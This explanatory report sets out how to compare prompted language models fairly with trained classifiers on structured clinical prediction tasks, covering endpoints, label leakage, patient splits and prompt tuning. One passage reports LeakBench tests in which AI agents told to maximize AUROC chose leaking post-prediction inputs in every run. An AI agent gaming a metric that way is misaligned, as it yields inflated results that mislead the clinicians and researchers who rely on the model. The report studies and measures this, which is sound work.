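# Comparing general-purpose language models with trained classifiers on a structured clinical prediction task: how to make the test fair

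## The two kinds of predictor and the question being asked

A clinical prediction model uses information about a patient to estimate the probability that they have a condition now (a diagnostic model) or that an event will happen to them later (a prognostic model). Medicine has used such models for decades. The Framingham score estimates cardiovascular risk, and FRAX estimates the risk of hip and other osteoporotic fractures. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for the field, describes the main purpose of these models as supporting decisions, such as whether to refer a patient for further tests or start a treatment.

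These models rely almost exclusively on structured data, according to *Will large language models transform clinical prediction?* (Yildiz, Nenadic and colleagues, 2025). Structured data fit in a table, where each row is a patient or a hospital stay and each column is a predictor such as age, heart rate, a laboratory value or a diagnosis code. A doctor's typed note is unstructured.

A structured clinical prediction task combines such a table with an endpoint and a prediction time. The endpoint is the event to predict, with its definition and time window, such as readmission within 30 days of discharge. The prediction time is when staff would make the prediction in real care, and the table may include only information available by then.

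Hospitals usually handle these tasks with a trained classifier, a model fitted to past patients whose outcomes are known. Researchers now also try prompted language models. These are general-purpose language models, like the one behind ChatGPT, that predict from a text prompt without any change to their weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour).

### An invented cohort

As an example, an invented hospital has records of 10,000 adult admissions, one per patient. The endpoint is death before discharge and the prediction time is 24 hours after admission, so the cohort includes only patients still in hospital at that point. Of the 10,000 patients, 1,000 (10%) died before discharge.

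The hospital sets aside 2,000 patients, 200 of whom died, as a test set. It will score both models on these patients once, after finalizing every other choice. The remaining 8,000 patients, 800 of whom died, form the development set. The hospital may use them for training, tuning, prompt design and recalibration (adjusting predicted risks to match local event rates).

Real studies use much the same task. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, predict 24 hours after admission whether adults still in hospital will die before discharge. Their data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Much of this literature relies on that database.

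### How a trained classifier reaches a risk

Training starts from rows whose endings are known. Each of the 8,000 development patients has a row of predictors and a label, 1 for death and 0 for survival. Logistic regression, the simplest classifier in common use, multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

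The x's are the patient's values and the b's are the coefficients. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the recorded deaths and survivals most probable. The software does this by minimizing a total error, to which each patient who died adds −log(risk) and each who survived adds −log(1 − risk). Confident mistakes therefore add the most error. For a patient who died, a predicted risk of 1% adds 4.6, while a predicted risk of 50% adds only 0.7.

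Suppose the fitted model gives odds of death of 1 to 9, a risk of 10%, for a patient with a blood lactate of 2 mmol/L. (Lactate tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen.) If the odds double with every further 2 mmol/L, an otherwise identical patient with a lactate of 6 mmol/L has odds of 4 to 9, a risk of 31%.

Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L or whether the patient is over 80. The algorithm builds the trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors that remain after the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. This allows the model to capture thresholds and combinations that a weighted sum misses, such as a drug that is dangerous only in patients with kidney failure. XGBoost and CatBoost are two implementations that often appear in comparisons with language models.

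In either case, the classifier learns about death in this hospital, including the overall level of risk, only from the 8,000 labelled rows. It does not use the column names, so renaming the lactate column "x7" before training would not change its predictions.

Dependence on labelled rows also creates a risk of overfitting, in which a model with many parameters and few patients fits accidents of the data. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, warn that overfitting makes a model look better than it is. This is why Collins and colleagues require that no participant appear in both the training data and the test data.

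### How a prompted language model reaches a number

Developers train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and then train it further to follow instructions. This training ordinarily does not include the outcomes of the invented hospital's patients. But the text does include a great deal of medical writing, in which high lactate and low blood pressure tend to appear alongside death.

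To use this knowledge, the researcher has to turn a table row into text, a step called serialization. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) builds the prompt from a description of the population, a description of the individual and a question about the outcome. For the invented cohort, a prompt might describe the population as adults 24 hours after admission to a general hospital, list "Age: 71 years. Heart rate: 118 per minute. Lactate: 4.1 mmol/L" and ask whether the patient will die before discharge.

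Cruz and colleagues point out that a classifier doesn't need a description of the population, because its training data define the population implicitly. Leaving the description out of a language model's prompt can matter a good deal. If patients with the same recorded characteristics die 10% of the time in one hospital and 20% in another, no single risk estimate can be right for both. A classifier trained in one of those hospitals learns the local rate from its labels, whereas a language model can only reflect what the prompt and its earlier training supply.

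Researchers commonly get a risk estimate from a language model in one of two ways. In the first, the prompt offers fixed answers, say A for death and B for survival, and the software reads the probabilities that the model assigns to A and B as the next token. If these are 0.12 and 0.48, with the rest spread over other tokens, the predicted risk of death is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48), or 20%. In the second, the model responds to the prompt by writing a probability, such as "0.20".

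Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked for a written probability between 0 and 1. They treated the answers as relative, "probability-like" scores rather than calibrated risks. That caution makes sense for either method, since neither involves checking the numbers against local patients' outcomes. The researcher still has to measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates.

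The prompt described so far is zero-shot because it contains no labelled patients. A few-shot prompt adds a small number of example patients and their outcomes. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as in-context learning, in which the model receives worked examples but its parameters do not change. Nothing therefore carries over from one prediction to the next, and the software has to send the examples again with every new patient.

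Fine-tuning updates a language model's weights using data from labelled patients. The result is closer to a trained classifier, although its training starts from a pretrained language model, so this report does not count it as a prompted language model.

The term "zero-shot" can mislead because it describes the prompt but not the model's training. Lee and colleagues tested MedJev on MIMIC-IV patients without labelled examples in the prompts, but they had first adapted the underlying model on MIMIC-IV clinical notes, which came from the same hospital. When training text includes the test data, or text about them, the problem is called pretraining contamination. It can make a model appear to predict outcomes when it is partly recalling them.

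### Three questions that studies often merge

Researchers disagree about how the two kinds of predictor compare. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025), *REACT-LLM* (2025) and *GLoC-EHR* (2026) report that trained models almost always do better. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, see the gap closing. They find that trained models still lead on structured records when data are ample, but that advanced language models often do better when data are scarce.

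Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of language model. For instance, the zero-shot models in *GLoC-EHR* were Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.3-70B, which are not among the strongest models of 2026. But testing newer models would not settle the disagreement, because "Which is better?" can mean at least three different things.

| Question | What must be equal | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement: can a ready-made language model replace a locally trained classifier? | Test patients, endpoint, prediction time, and the patient information available to each model | The number of labelled patients: the full development set for the classifier, none for the language model |
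| Equal data: which learns more from the same few labelled patients? | The same test conditions, plus the labelled patients themselves | Knowledge from earlier training, and the way each model uses the examples |
| Best build: which predicts better when each is built as well as possible? | The same test conditions, plus access to the full development set and a serious effort at tuning | Model design, fine-tuning, computing cost, and the format of the record |

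The replacement question matters most to hospitals that cannot build a model or would rather not. Brown and colleagues note that a community hospital may lack the data, computing power and staff to build one. In a recent example of the design, Kuo and colleagues compared ChatGPT with an XGBoost model already trained on 1,016 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain. ChatGPT received no such training. Both models got the same 18 variables for the same 435 test patients.

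A replacement study can fairly give the classifier labelled data that the language model lacks, because the ready-made model's advantage is that it needs no local labels. The comparison becomes unfair if the classifier is weaker than the one the hospital could really have, for instance because the researchers trained it on a fraction of the available patients. It also becomes unfair if the language model receives local labels without the study saying so. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe a way to recalibrate predicted risks with 50 to 200 labelled patients. This is a modest requirement, but in the invented cohort 200 patients would include about 20 deaths, and somebody would have to collect those records. A study that recalibrates with 200 patients should present the result as a ready-made model plus 200 labelled local patients.

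A hospital with no usable data cannot train a classifier on 8,000 of its own patients, so comparing a language model with such a classifier does little to help it choose. Its realistic alternative to a language model is a published risk score or a model built elsewhere. Efthimiou and colleagues advise researchers to look for an existing model before developing a new one, and the same advice applies to choosing what to compare a language model with.

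The equal-data question is how well each kind of predictor learns from the same number of labelled patients. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) gave both kinds 10, 20 or 50 labelled patients. The conventional models used these patients for fitting and tuning, while the language models received all of them as examples in every prompt. Repeating such a test with different numbers of patients produces a learning curve, which plots performance against the number of labelled patients available.

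A classifier can learn little from a very small sample. At 10% mortality, a representative sample of 20 patients contains two deaths, and many different rules would separate those two patients from the other 18. A language model can draw on medical knowledge to favour the plausible rules. Bigan and Dufour see this as the source of its potential advantage, so a study should not try to remove it. The two predictors' use of local labels does have to match. If the researchers choose the best prompt by checking it against 500 additional patients with known outcomes, the language model has used 520 labelled patients, whatever the prompt contains.

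Pretraining can also give a model useful prior knowledge that isn't medical. Bigan and Dufour also included TabPFN, a model for tabular data pretrained on synthetic datasets. Comparing a language model with both TabPFN and logistic regression helps show whether an advantage comes from medical knowledge or from useful pretraining of any kind.

The best-build question drops the limit on labelled patients for both sides. The language model may be fine-tuned, and the classifier should get carefully prepared predictors and proper tuning. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) fine-tuned language models on hospital records and compared them with XGBoost and several other trained models. The models could accept different amounts of history, so the researchers kept each patient's most recent events that fitted within the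 limits of both the language model and the code-based models. All the models worked from the same events except two with shorter limits.

Even so, models given the same events may not receive the same information. XGBoost received counts of each code, which discard the order of events, while the language model received the events in sequence. That difference may be acceptable in a comparison of two complete systems, but if the aim is to find the best possible XGBoost model, a critic could reasonably ask for predictors that capture trends and recent values.

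The study by Gupta and colleagues also shows how one paper can address more than one question. They tested the same base model, Mistral-7B, with a zero-shot prompt and again after fine-tuning. The zero-shot result bears on the replacement question and the fine-tuned result on the best-build question, so a summary that reported only "the language model's" score would be ambiguous. Zhan and colleagues, who worked with discharge summaries instead of tables, avoided this ambiguity by stating that they included classifiers trained on labelled patients as reference points, "not as like-for-like alternatives to prompting".

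Whether a comparison is fair therefore depends on what it is for. Suppose the invented hospital trains gradient-boosted trees on all 8,000 development patients, gives a language model a zero-shot prompt, and finds that the trees predict clearly better on the 2,000 test patients. This is a fair test of whether to replace the trees, and the result is a reason to keep them. It does not show which model learns more from a given number of patients, because the language model had no labelled patients to learn from.

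Now suppose the hospital trains the trees on only 20 patients, puts the same 20 in the language model's prompt, and finds that the language model does better. This is a fair test of learning from 20 patients, and it would interest a clinic that treats a rare disease. But it gives this hospital no reason to stop using its trees, because the hospital can train them on another 7,980 development patients. Requiring the same data for both predictors would rule out the first test and allow the second, even though this hospital needs the first.

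## Fixing the endpoint, the prediction time and the permitted inputs

Both models have to perform the same task, whatever question the study is meant to answer. Before running either model, the research team should write down the eligible patients, the endpoint, the prediction time and the permitted inputs. The invented hospital example already specifies all of these except the inputs, which should be limited to values that staff could have read in the record by the 24-hour mark.

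Eligibility is easy to get wrong because researchers pick patients from a database in which every stay has already ended. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) advises selecting patients using only information available when the first prediction is due. If a team wants to predict deaths among heart patients and finds them by their diagnosis codes at discharge, it selects a group that nobody could have identified at the prediction time. The team could instead use the reason for admission or codes from earlier stays, or start predicting when a patient moves to the cardiology ward. A minimum length of stay causes a similar problem. If the invented hospital kept only stays of at least three days, it would exclude patients who died on the second day, although nobody could have known at 24 hours which patients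 those would be.

The endpoint needs a time window even when the event is as definite as death. A patient who is discharged to a hospice and dies two days later counts as a survivor under "death before discharge" and as a death under "death within 30 days of admission". The window also has to start while the outcome is still uncertain. Albu and colleagues give the example of predicting death as staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. A model would do well at this, but it would be detecting a decision the staff already know about. Albu and colleagues suggest considering a broader endpoint, such as one that counts either death or transfer to palliative care.

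### One set of labels for both models

The team should compute one label per patient and use it to train the classifier, write any few-shot examples and score both models. This is simple for death but harder for an endpoint such as acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, because there are at least two ways to identify it in a hospital database. One is to use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) diagnosis codes that hospitals assign to each stay, largely for billing. Another is to apply a rule based on laboratory values, such as a blood level of creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove) above some limit.

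An endpoint defined by diagnosis codes can differ greatly from one defined by laboratory results. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared the two for seven conditions in about 244,000 admissions to a children's hospital in Toronto and to Stanford's hospitals for children and adults. Among the Stanford adults, 26.1% of admissions had a creatinine level above the normal range, but only 5.9% had a code for acute kidney injury. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a slightly high creatinine level is not always an acute injury. But the codes also missed many clear cases. Averaged over the study's comparisons, their sensitivity was 0.203, so they picked up about a fifth of the admissions that met the laboratory definition. Their specificity was 0.984, so they seldom appeared in admissions that did not meet it.

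Code-based labels can favour the classifier over the language model. At the Stanford rates, 261 of 1,000 admissions have high creatinine and 59 have the code. If a language model asked about kidney injury flagged exactly those 261, at least 202 would be false alarms under the code-based labels. A classifier trained on the same labels learns to predict the codes, including their omissions. It can then score better partly because it has learned local billing habits, which a zero-shot model has no way to learn.

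Coding habits also vary between hospitals. Guo and colleagues found kidney injury codes in 0.3% of admissions in Toronto and 4.6% of children's admissions at Stanford, although the shares with abnormal creatinine were much closer, at 7.7% and 9.2%. A classifier that learned the code-based rate at one hospital would predict a rate far from the coded rate at the other.

Laboratory labels also have faults. A patient who was not tested cannot have an abnormal result, and the Toronto hospital tested less often than Stanford did. Albu and colleagues also warn that definitions can be so complicated that two programmers will implement them differently, which is another reason to compute the labels once and share them. For an acute event, though, laboratory results have a major advantage because they come with times. An undated code cannot show whether the kidneys failed before or after the prediction,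 but dated results let the team exclude patients who already meet the definition at the prediction time.

The prompt should then describe the same event as the label. If the label means that creatinine reaches 1.5 times the patient's baseline within seven days, the prompt should state this definition, because "Will this patient develop kidney problems?" is a different question.

### Marking each input as available or unavailable

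Label leakage occurs when the inputs carry information about the outcome that would not exist at the prediction time. It can affect any model that receives those inputs, unlike pretraining contamination, which concerns a language model's training data. To prevent leakage, the team lists every field and works out when staff could first have read its value.

A laboratory result can have several timestamps: when a doctor ordered the test, when a nurse took the sample, and when the laboratory released the preliminary and final results. Albu and colleagues recommend using the result time for inputs and the sample time for outcomes. Suppose a nurse takes blood at hour 3 and the laboratory reports bacteria in it at hour 40. The team should date the infection to hour 3 when it is the outcome, but must not give the result to a model that predicts at hour 24, because nobody had it yet.

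Some fields have no time at all. Here the guide's cautious option is to place the value at the end of the period it belongs to, which means the end of the stay for a diagnosis code and the end of the day for a drug order with only a date. Applied to the invented hospital, these rules give a table like this one:

| Field | When staff could read it | Permitted at 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Age; heart rate measured at hour 20 | By hour 20 | Yes |
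| Lactate sampled at hour 23, reported at hour 25 | Hour 25 | No |
| Highest lactate of the whole stay | Discharge | No, but the team can recalculate it from results reported by hour 24 |
| Drug order dated the day after admission, no time given | End of that day, by the cautious rule | No |
| Diagnosis codes finalized after an earlier stay | Before this admission | Yes |
| Diagnosis and procedure codes for this stay | After discharge | No |
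| Length of stay; discharge destination | Discharge | No |
| Do-not-resuscitate order entered at hour 10 | Hour 10 | Yes |

The last row shows a limit of the method. A do-not-resuscitate order from hour 10 is not leakage, because staff can see it at hour 24. But it records their judgement that the patient may die, so a model that relies on it may add little to what they already know. The team could report results with and without patients who have these orders.

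### Diagnosis codes as inputs

Diagnostic codes from the current stay are probably the best-documented source of leakage in this field. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could predict death in hospital from those codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory values or drugs. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death, training the models on earlier admissions and testing them on later ones. The models were logistic regression, XGBoost and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

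All three models had very high AUROCs: 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for the random forest. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting half, and 0.5 is no better than chance. All three scored higher than published models that had used the same database and many more kinds of predictor.

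The most influential codes help explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113, and a code for a palliative care encounter by 98. A code for bleeding around the brain with deep coma had the largest multiplier, 390, but that estimate was very imprecise. When Ramadan and colleagues ranked the codes by their importance to the other two models, palliative care came first in the random forest and do-not-resuscitate status in XGBoost. A code for brain death nearly restates the endpoint, and a code for cardiac arrest may describe the patient's last hour.

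Leakage accounts for only part of the AUROC of 0.97, because a stay's codes also include long-standing illnesses, such as diabetes, that staff knew about on arrival. The study did not test a version limited to codes for these illnesses.

To see how common the practice is, Ramadan and colleagues went through studies based on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, starting with those that had the most citations per year, until they had 100 that built prediction models. Of these, 92 predicted an event within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The figure applies only to studies of these two databases and does not show how much each study gained from using the codes.

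Keeping only the codes that a hospital has flagged as "present on admission" can still let in diagnoses made later in the stay. Ramadan and colleagues point out that US rules tell coders to assign the flag after they have coded the condition. The flag means that the patient had the condition on arrival, whether or not staff had recognized it by then. A cancer that doctors discover on day five can therefore be flagged as present on admission.

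### How much leaking inputs add

A direct way to measure leakage is to fit the same model with and without the suspect fields. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *LeakBench*, as part of a test of AI agents that build clinical prediction models. They also cite their own separate study of inpatient deaths, in which average precision was 0.242 with variables consistent with admission and 0.444 with all the leaking variables included. They used these values to set the strength of the leak in an artificial dataset.

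Average precision measures how well a model concentrates events at the top of its ranking. For each patient who died, the researcher calculates the share of deaths among all patients ranked at that position or higher, then averages these shares. The result estimates the area under the precision-recall curve, the term Bao and colleagues use.

The same pattern appeared in 430,731 real admissions from MIMIC-IV. The prediction time was 24 hours after admission, so the clean model could use early laboratory results. The leaking inputs were later results, length of stay and procedures. The leak raised average precision by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07.

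This can happen in the invented hospital's test set, which has 200 deaths and 1,800 survivors. Suppose a model without the leaking field ranks 200 survivors above everyone who died and the other 1,600 below. Each patient who died then ranks above 1,600 of the 1,800 survivors, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Average precision is only about 0.31, because survivors fill the top 200 places. If adding the leaking field moves all the patients who died to the top, both measures rise to 1, an increase of 0.11 in AUROC and 0.69 in average precision.

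AUROC changes less because it is the share of all pairs of a death and a survivor that the model ranks correctly, and the clean model already ranked most of those pairs correctly. The effect is stronger for rarer events. With 200 deaths among 10,000 patients, the same 200 misplaced survivors would lower AUROC by only 0.02. A reader who sees AUROC rise from 0.85 to 0.92 might therefore credit good modelling, when the model has used a great deal of information recorded after the prediction time.

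The clean scores in such tests may be too high. In another dataset, from 12 Chinese hospitals, Bao and colleagues treated diagnoses flagged as present on admission as clean inputs. If those hospitals assign the flags as late as American ones do, the clean model's inputs still included some hindsight, and the measured effect of leakage is too small.

A team that asks an agent to build its classifier should state the prediction time in the request. In LeakBench tests from September 2026, Bao and colleagues told agents based on GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to maximize AUROC. Without a stated prediction time, each agent chose leaking inputs in all ten of its runs. When told to predict at admission and use no later information, neither agent chose them in any run. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided leaking inputs under both instructions, but it was run only three times with each.

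### ClinicalBench and the current visit

*ClinicalBench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2024) is one of the largest comparisons of the two kinds of predictor. It tests 11 trained models and 22 language models on data from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The three tasks are to predict death during the current visit, the length of that visit (up to one week, one to two weeks, or longer) and later readmission. The researchers included only adults and only each patient's first visit. They gave the models age, sex and the visit's diagnoses, procedures and drugs, with the codes converted into words for the language models.

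The trained models clearly outperformed the general-purpose language models. The table gives the best AUROC on MIMIC-III from each group. The nine language models were all small, dated from 2024 or earlier, and were prompted without examples.

| Task | Best trained model | Best general-purpose language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 0.948 (support vector machine) | 0.838 (Llama3-8B) | 0.110 |
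| Death during the visit | 0.960 (XGBoost) | 0.868 (Mistral-7B) | 0.091 |
| Readmission | 0.717 (support vector machine) | 0.472 (Mistral-7B) | 0.246 |

Six language models adapted to medicine did about as well as the general-purpose ones. Larger models and other prompts helped in some cases, but the language models still did worse than the trained classifiers.

The descriptions of the first two tasks set no prediction time, and the diagnoses, procedures and drugs come from the visit whose outcome the models have to predict, so the inputs can reveal the outcome. One of the published length-of-stay prompts includes an example patient who had mechanical ventilation "for 96 consecutive hours or more", which means the patient stayed at least four days. The drug list also gives clues about length of stay, since a longer stay leaves more time to prescribe drugs. For death, XGBoost's AUROC of 0.960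 is close to what Ramadan and colleagues obtained from diagnosis codes alone, so hindsight probably contributed to it.

Readmission is less exposed to leakage because a hospital would predict it at discharge, when staff already know which procedures and drugs the patient received, although the final diagnosis codes may still be missing. Albu and colleagues note that errors of timing matter less for predictions made at the end of a stay. The trained models also had their largest lead on readmission, so leakage is unlikely to be the whole reason for their lead in ClinicalBench. But the scores for death and length of stay do not show how well either kind of model would predict early in a stay, or how large the difference between them would be.

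### Does a shared flaw cancel out?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ICD codes can be incomplete, or can exaggerate illness because hospitals use them for billing, but they say that "this limitation applies equally to all benchmarked methods". They are discussing the quality of the codes and do not mention timing. A reader could still apply the same argument to leakage, reasoning that both models saw the same leaking fields, so both scores are too high and the comparison is still valid.

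This works only if both models gain equally from the leak, which is doubtful. A trained classifier can exploit a leak that makes no medical sense, because it learns from the labels which fields go with survival. In the study by Ramadan and colleagues, a code for a superficial injury of the cornea was the 17th most important feature for XGBoost. They suspect that staff record such minor problems mainly when a patient is stable. A zero-shot language model would be unlikely to make that connection. But it can use a phrase like "brain death" without any labelled examples, while a classifier trained on 20 patients has probably never seen that code. Leakage may therefore help the classifier more when labelled data are plentiful and the language model more when they are scarce.

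*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) used emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV and prepared several descriptions of each patient. One used mainly information available on arrival, namely the emergency department's triage record and the patient's earlier medical history. Another was the history section of the discharge summary, which a doctor writes once the diagnosis is known. (ClinicRealm used discharge summaries to predict in-hospital death.) A third was a summary written by a language model in the style of existing benchmarks. The models had to choose the correct diagnosis from 50 groups.

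Four language models averaged 25.4% correct with the arrival text, 39.7% with the benchmark-style summary and 45.3% with the discharge history. A simple classifier, trained on the words in each kind of text, improved by similar amounts. So far this supports the idea that a shared flaw cancels out. But the researchers also gave one of the language models, Qwen2.5-14B, a differently worded prompt:

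| Text | Trained text classifier | Qwen2.5-14B, main prompt | Qwen2.5-14B, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival information | 33.1% | 24.4% | 19.1% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 48.1% | 39.3% | 29.1% |
| Discharge history | 55.1% | 45.1% | 26.2% |

Switching from the arrival text to the discharge history widens the classifier's lead from 8.7 to 10.0 percentage points with the main prompt, and from 14.0 to 28.9 points with the reworded prompt. The patients and texts are the same for both prompts, so the effect of the shared flaw on the comparison depends heavily on how well the prompt lets the language model use the extra information. Some of that information is legitimate, because a doctor could have learned part of the history by asking at arrival, and the database has no bedside notes from that time. Zhu, Li and Mao therefore treat the gains as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

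They also found that hindsight barely changed the ranking of six diagnostic agents. Kendall's tau between the rankings on the arrival text and the benchmark-style summary was 0.87, where 1 means the rankings are identical. This is reassuring for comparisons among language models, but it is weaker evidence for comparisons between a language model and a trained classifier, since all six agents were language models and may use hindsight in similar ways.

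The models' ranking can change when only one of them uses leaking inputs. On LeakBench's artificial dataset, a model with leaking inputs had an average precision of 0.45, ahead of a clean logistic regression at 0.33. When Bao and colleagues refitted the leaking model without those inputs, its average precision fell to 0.27. A language model that receives a leaking field but cannot interpret it is at much the same disadvantage as the clean model.

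### A leakage audit

A team can find out whether leakage affects a particular comparison by removing the suspect fields and running both models again. It should do this within the development set, holding back some of those patients for scoring, so that the final test set stays untouched.

The audit starts with a timestamp for every field. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored the value, and advise checking with clinicians and data specialists what each timestamp means. A field calculated from other fields becomes available only when the last of its sources does. If nobody can say where a field came from, it is safest to treat it as unavailable, as Bao and colleagues do.

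Searching for suspicious field names cannot replace checking where each field comes from. When Bao and colleagues gave the leaking fields harmless-sounding names, for instance by calling length of stay a "severity index", a filter based on names went from catching the leak in all ten runs to catching it in none. A check based on each field's origin still caught it every time. Searching for names is also not enough in free text. After Zhu, Li and Mao deleted the names of diagnoses from their texts, the advantage of the benchmark-style summary over the arrival text was 14.8 points, about the same as the 14.2 points before.

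Next, the team drops every field that is unavailable or doubtful and reruns both models. This means retraining and retuning the classifier and rewriting the language model's prompts, including any example patients. Suppose the invented hospital's trees have an AUROC of 0.95 and the language model 0.86 with every field, and 0.84 and 0.82 without the suspect fields. Leakage accounted for much of the trees' apparent lead, which has shrunk from 0.09 to 0.02. The hospital should base its decision on the results without the suspect fields.

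Dropping a whole field can remove legitimate information. This stay's codes include conditions such as diabetes that staff knew about from the start, so part of the fall in performance comes from losing those. Where possible, the team should replace the field with a version whose timing is reliable, such as codes from earlier stays or a dated list of the patient's known problems, and run both models again. MIMIC-IV has no dated problem list, and ClinicalBench kept only first visits, so its patients have no earlier codes. A clean rerun of its tasks on death and length of stay would have to rely on other inputs, such as vital signs and laboratory results from the first day.

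## Dividing the patients and keeping the test set unseen

A test score estimates how well a model will predict for new patients. The estimate is sound only if the test patients' outcomes have not influenced either model. For a trained classifier, the team can ensure this by dividing the data properly. A prompted language model needs the same careful division, but it has also learned from a huge body of text that somebody else chose and the team usually cannot inspect.

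### Splitting by patient and by date

The invented hospital has one admission per patient, so dividing the admissions also divides the patients, but most real databases contain repeat visits. Suppose the endpoint is readmission within 30 days, and a man with severe heart failure is readmitted after each of four stays. If three stays go into the development set and the fourth into the test set, gradient-boosted trees can learn that his unusual combination of codes and laboratory values is associated with readmission. They may then predict the fourth outcome correctly without having learned much about other patients. A language model has a similar advantage if its prompt includes one of his earlier stays as an example.

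The remedy is to assign each patient to either the training set or the test set. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing emergency patients at admission, splits MIMIC-IV this way. All of a patient's visits stay in the same set, with 113,814 visits for training and 6,975 for testing.

A dataset can list the same person under two patient numbers, so checking patient numbers doesn't catch every repeat. Bigan and Dufour therefore searched for pairs of patients who differed on every feature by at most 5% of that feature's standard deviation. Among 500 gastric cancer patients, they found three pairs with identical features but opposite outcomes, and removed them. With only eight features per patient, some of these pairs may have been different people. Keeping both members of a pair on the same side of the split would prevent overlap between the training and test sets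 without discarding anybody.

A split by calendar time is usually better than a random one, because the hospital will use the model on patients who arrive after those in the development set. Treatments, laboratory equipment and coding habits change, and a random split hides the effect of these changes by mixing the periods. If the invented hospital's records cover five years, it could use the first four for development and the fifth for testing. For a patient with stays in both periods, it could drop the earlier stays from the development set, so that the test set still includes returning patients.

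Splitting patients by date is harder in MIMIC-IV, which shifts each patient's dates to protect privacy and gives only a range of years. These ranges still allow a rough split. *Osler* (2026), which introduces two open medical decision models, holds out patients from 2014 onward and puts no patient in both the training and test sets.

### Preparing the data without using the test patients

Preprocessing also uses numbers calculated from patient data, such as the median that replaces a missing lactate or the mean and standard deviation used to rescale each variable. The team should calculate these from the development set only, then apply the same numbers to the test patients. While tuning their conventional models, Bigan and Dufour went further and recalculated the scaling inside each smaller training portion.

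Calculating the median from all 10,000 patients instead of 8,000 would probably do little harm, because the two medians would differ little. Selecting predictors from all 10,000 is more dangerous because it uses the outcomes. If the team searches thousands of diagnosis codes for those most strongly associated with death, it will pick some partly because of chance patterns among the test deaths, and the classifier will then appear to predict those deaths.

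Any statistics used to write the language model's prompt should also come from the development set. These include the cutoff for describing a lactate level as "in the highest tenth for this hospital" and death rates, such as a statement that 10% of similar patients die.

### Scoring both models on the same patients

Running a large language model on every test patient can be expensive, so researchers sometimes use a sample. Li and colleagues asked a clinician to diagnose 1,000 randomly chosen visits, while most models received the full test set. The clinician had an F1 score of 0.31, and GPT-5.5 had 0.40. F1 combines the share of true diagnoses found with the share of listed diagnoses that are correct. They rightly mark the clinician's result as not directly comparable. Scoring the models on the same 1,000 visits would make it comparable.

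Suppose the invented hospital can afford to run the language model on only 500 of its 2,000 test patients. It should draw the 500 at random before running either model, and score the trees on those 500 as well. With about 50 deaths in the sample, a model whose true AUROC is 0.80 would typically score about 0.04 too high or too low by chance, compared with 0.02 on the full test set. If the two models were scored on different patients, chance alone could produce a gap of several hundredths between their scores.

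The sample should also have the same death rate as the hospital. If the team takes all 200 patients who died and 300 survivors, mortality in the sample is 40% instead of 10%. The team would then be measuring average precision and calibration on a much sicker population, unless it reweights the results.

### Choosing a prompt is a form of tuning

Trying several prompts on the test set and reporting the best score is the same mistake as doing so with 20 classifier settings. In both cases, the team uses the test patients' outcomes to choose a predictor, and then uses the same outcomes to measure how good it is. Few researchers would do this with a classifier, but the mistake is easier to make with prompts because rewording a sentence does not feel like training.

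Suppose the team tries 20 prompts, each with a true AUROC of 0.80. On the invented test set, their scores will vary by about 0.02 through chance. If those variations were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.84 on average. The real inflation would be smaller, because the prompts are all tested on the same patients, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Even so, a language model with a true AUROC of 0.80 could outscore trees with a true AUROC of 0.82.

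Prompts also differ in real quality, so looking for a good one is worthwhile. In the hindsight study by Zhu, Li and Mao, a reworded prompt made one model much less accurate on the same texts. The invented hospital could set aside 1,000 of its 8,000 development patients, compare the 20 prompts on them, and commit to the best one. Before opening the test set, it should also fix the language model's version, its settings and the rule for reading its answers.

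If somebody then reads the test errors and improves the prompt, the 2,000 test patients become development patients, and the hospital needs new ones for an unbiased score. Running many language models on the test set and reporting only the best causes the same problem, as does reusing a prompt that an earlier paper chose using the same public test patients.

### When the language model has already seen the data

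None of these steps prevents pretraining contamination, which happened before the team began its work. Even a split by date does not help if the whole database is older than the language model.

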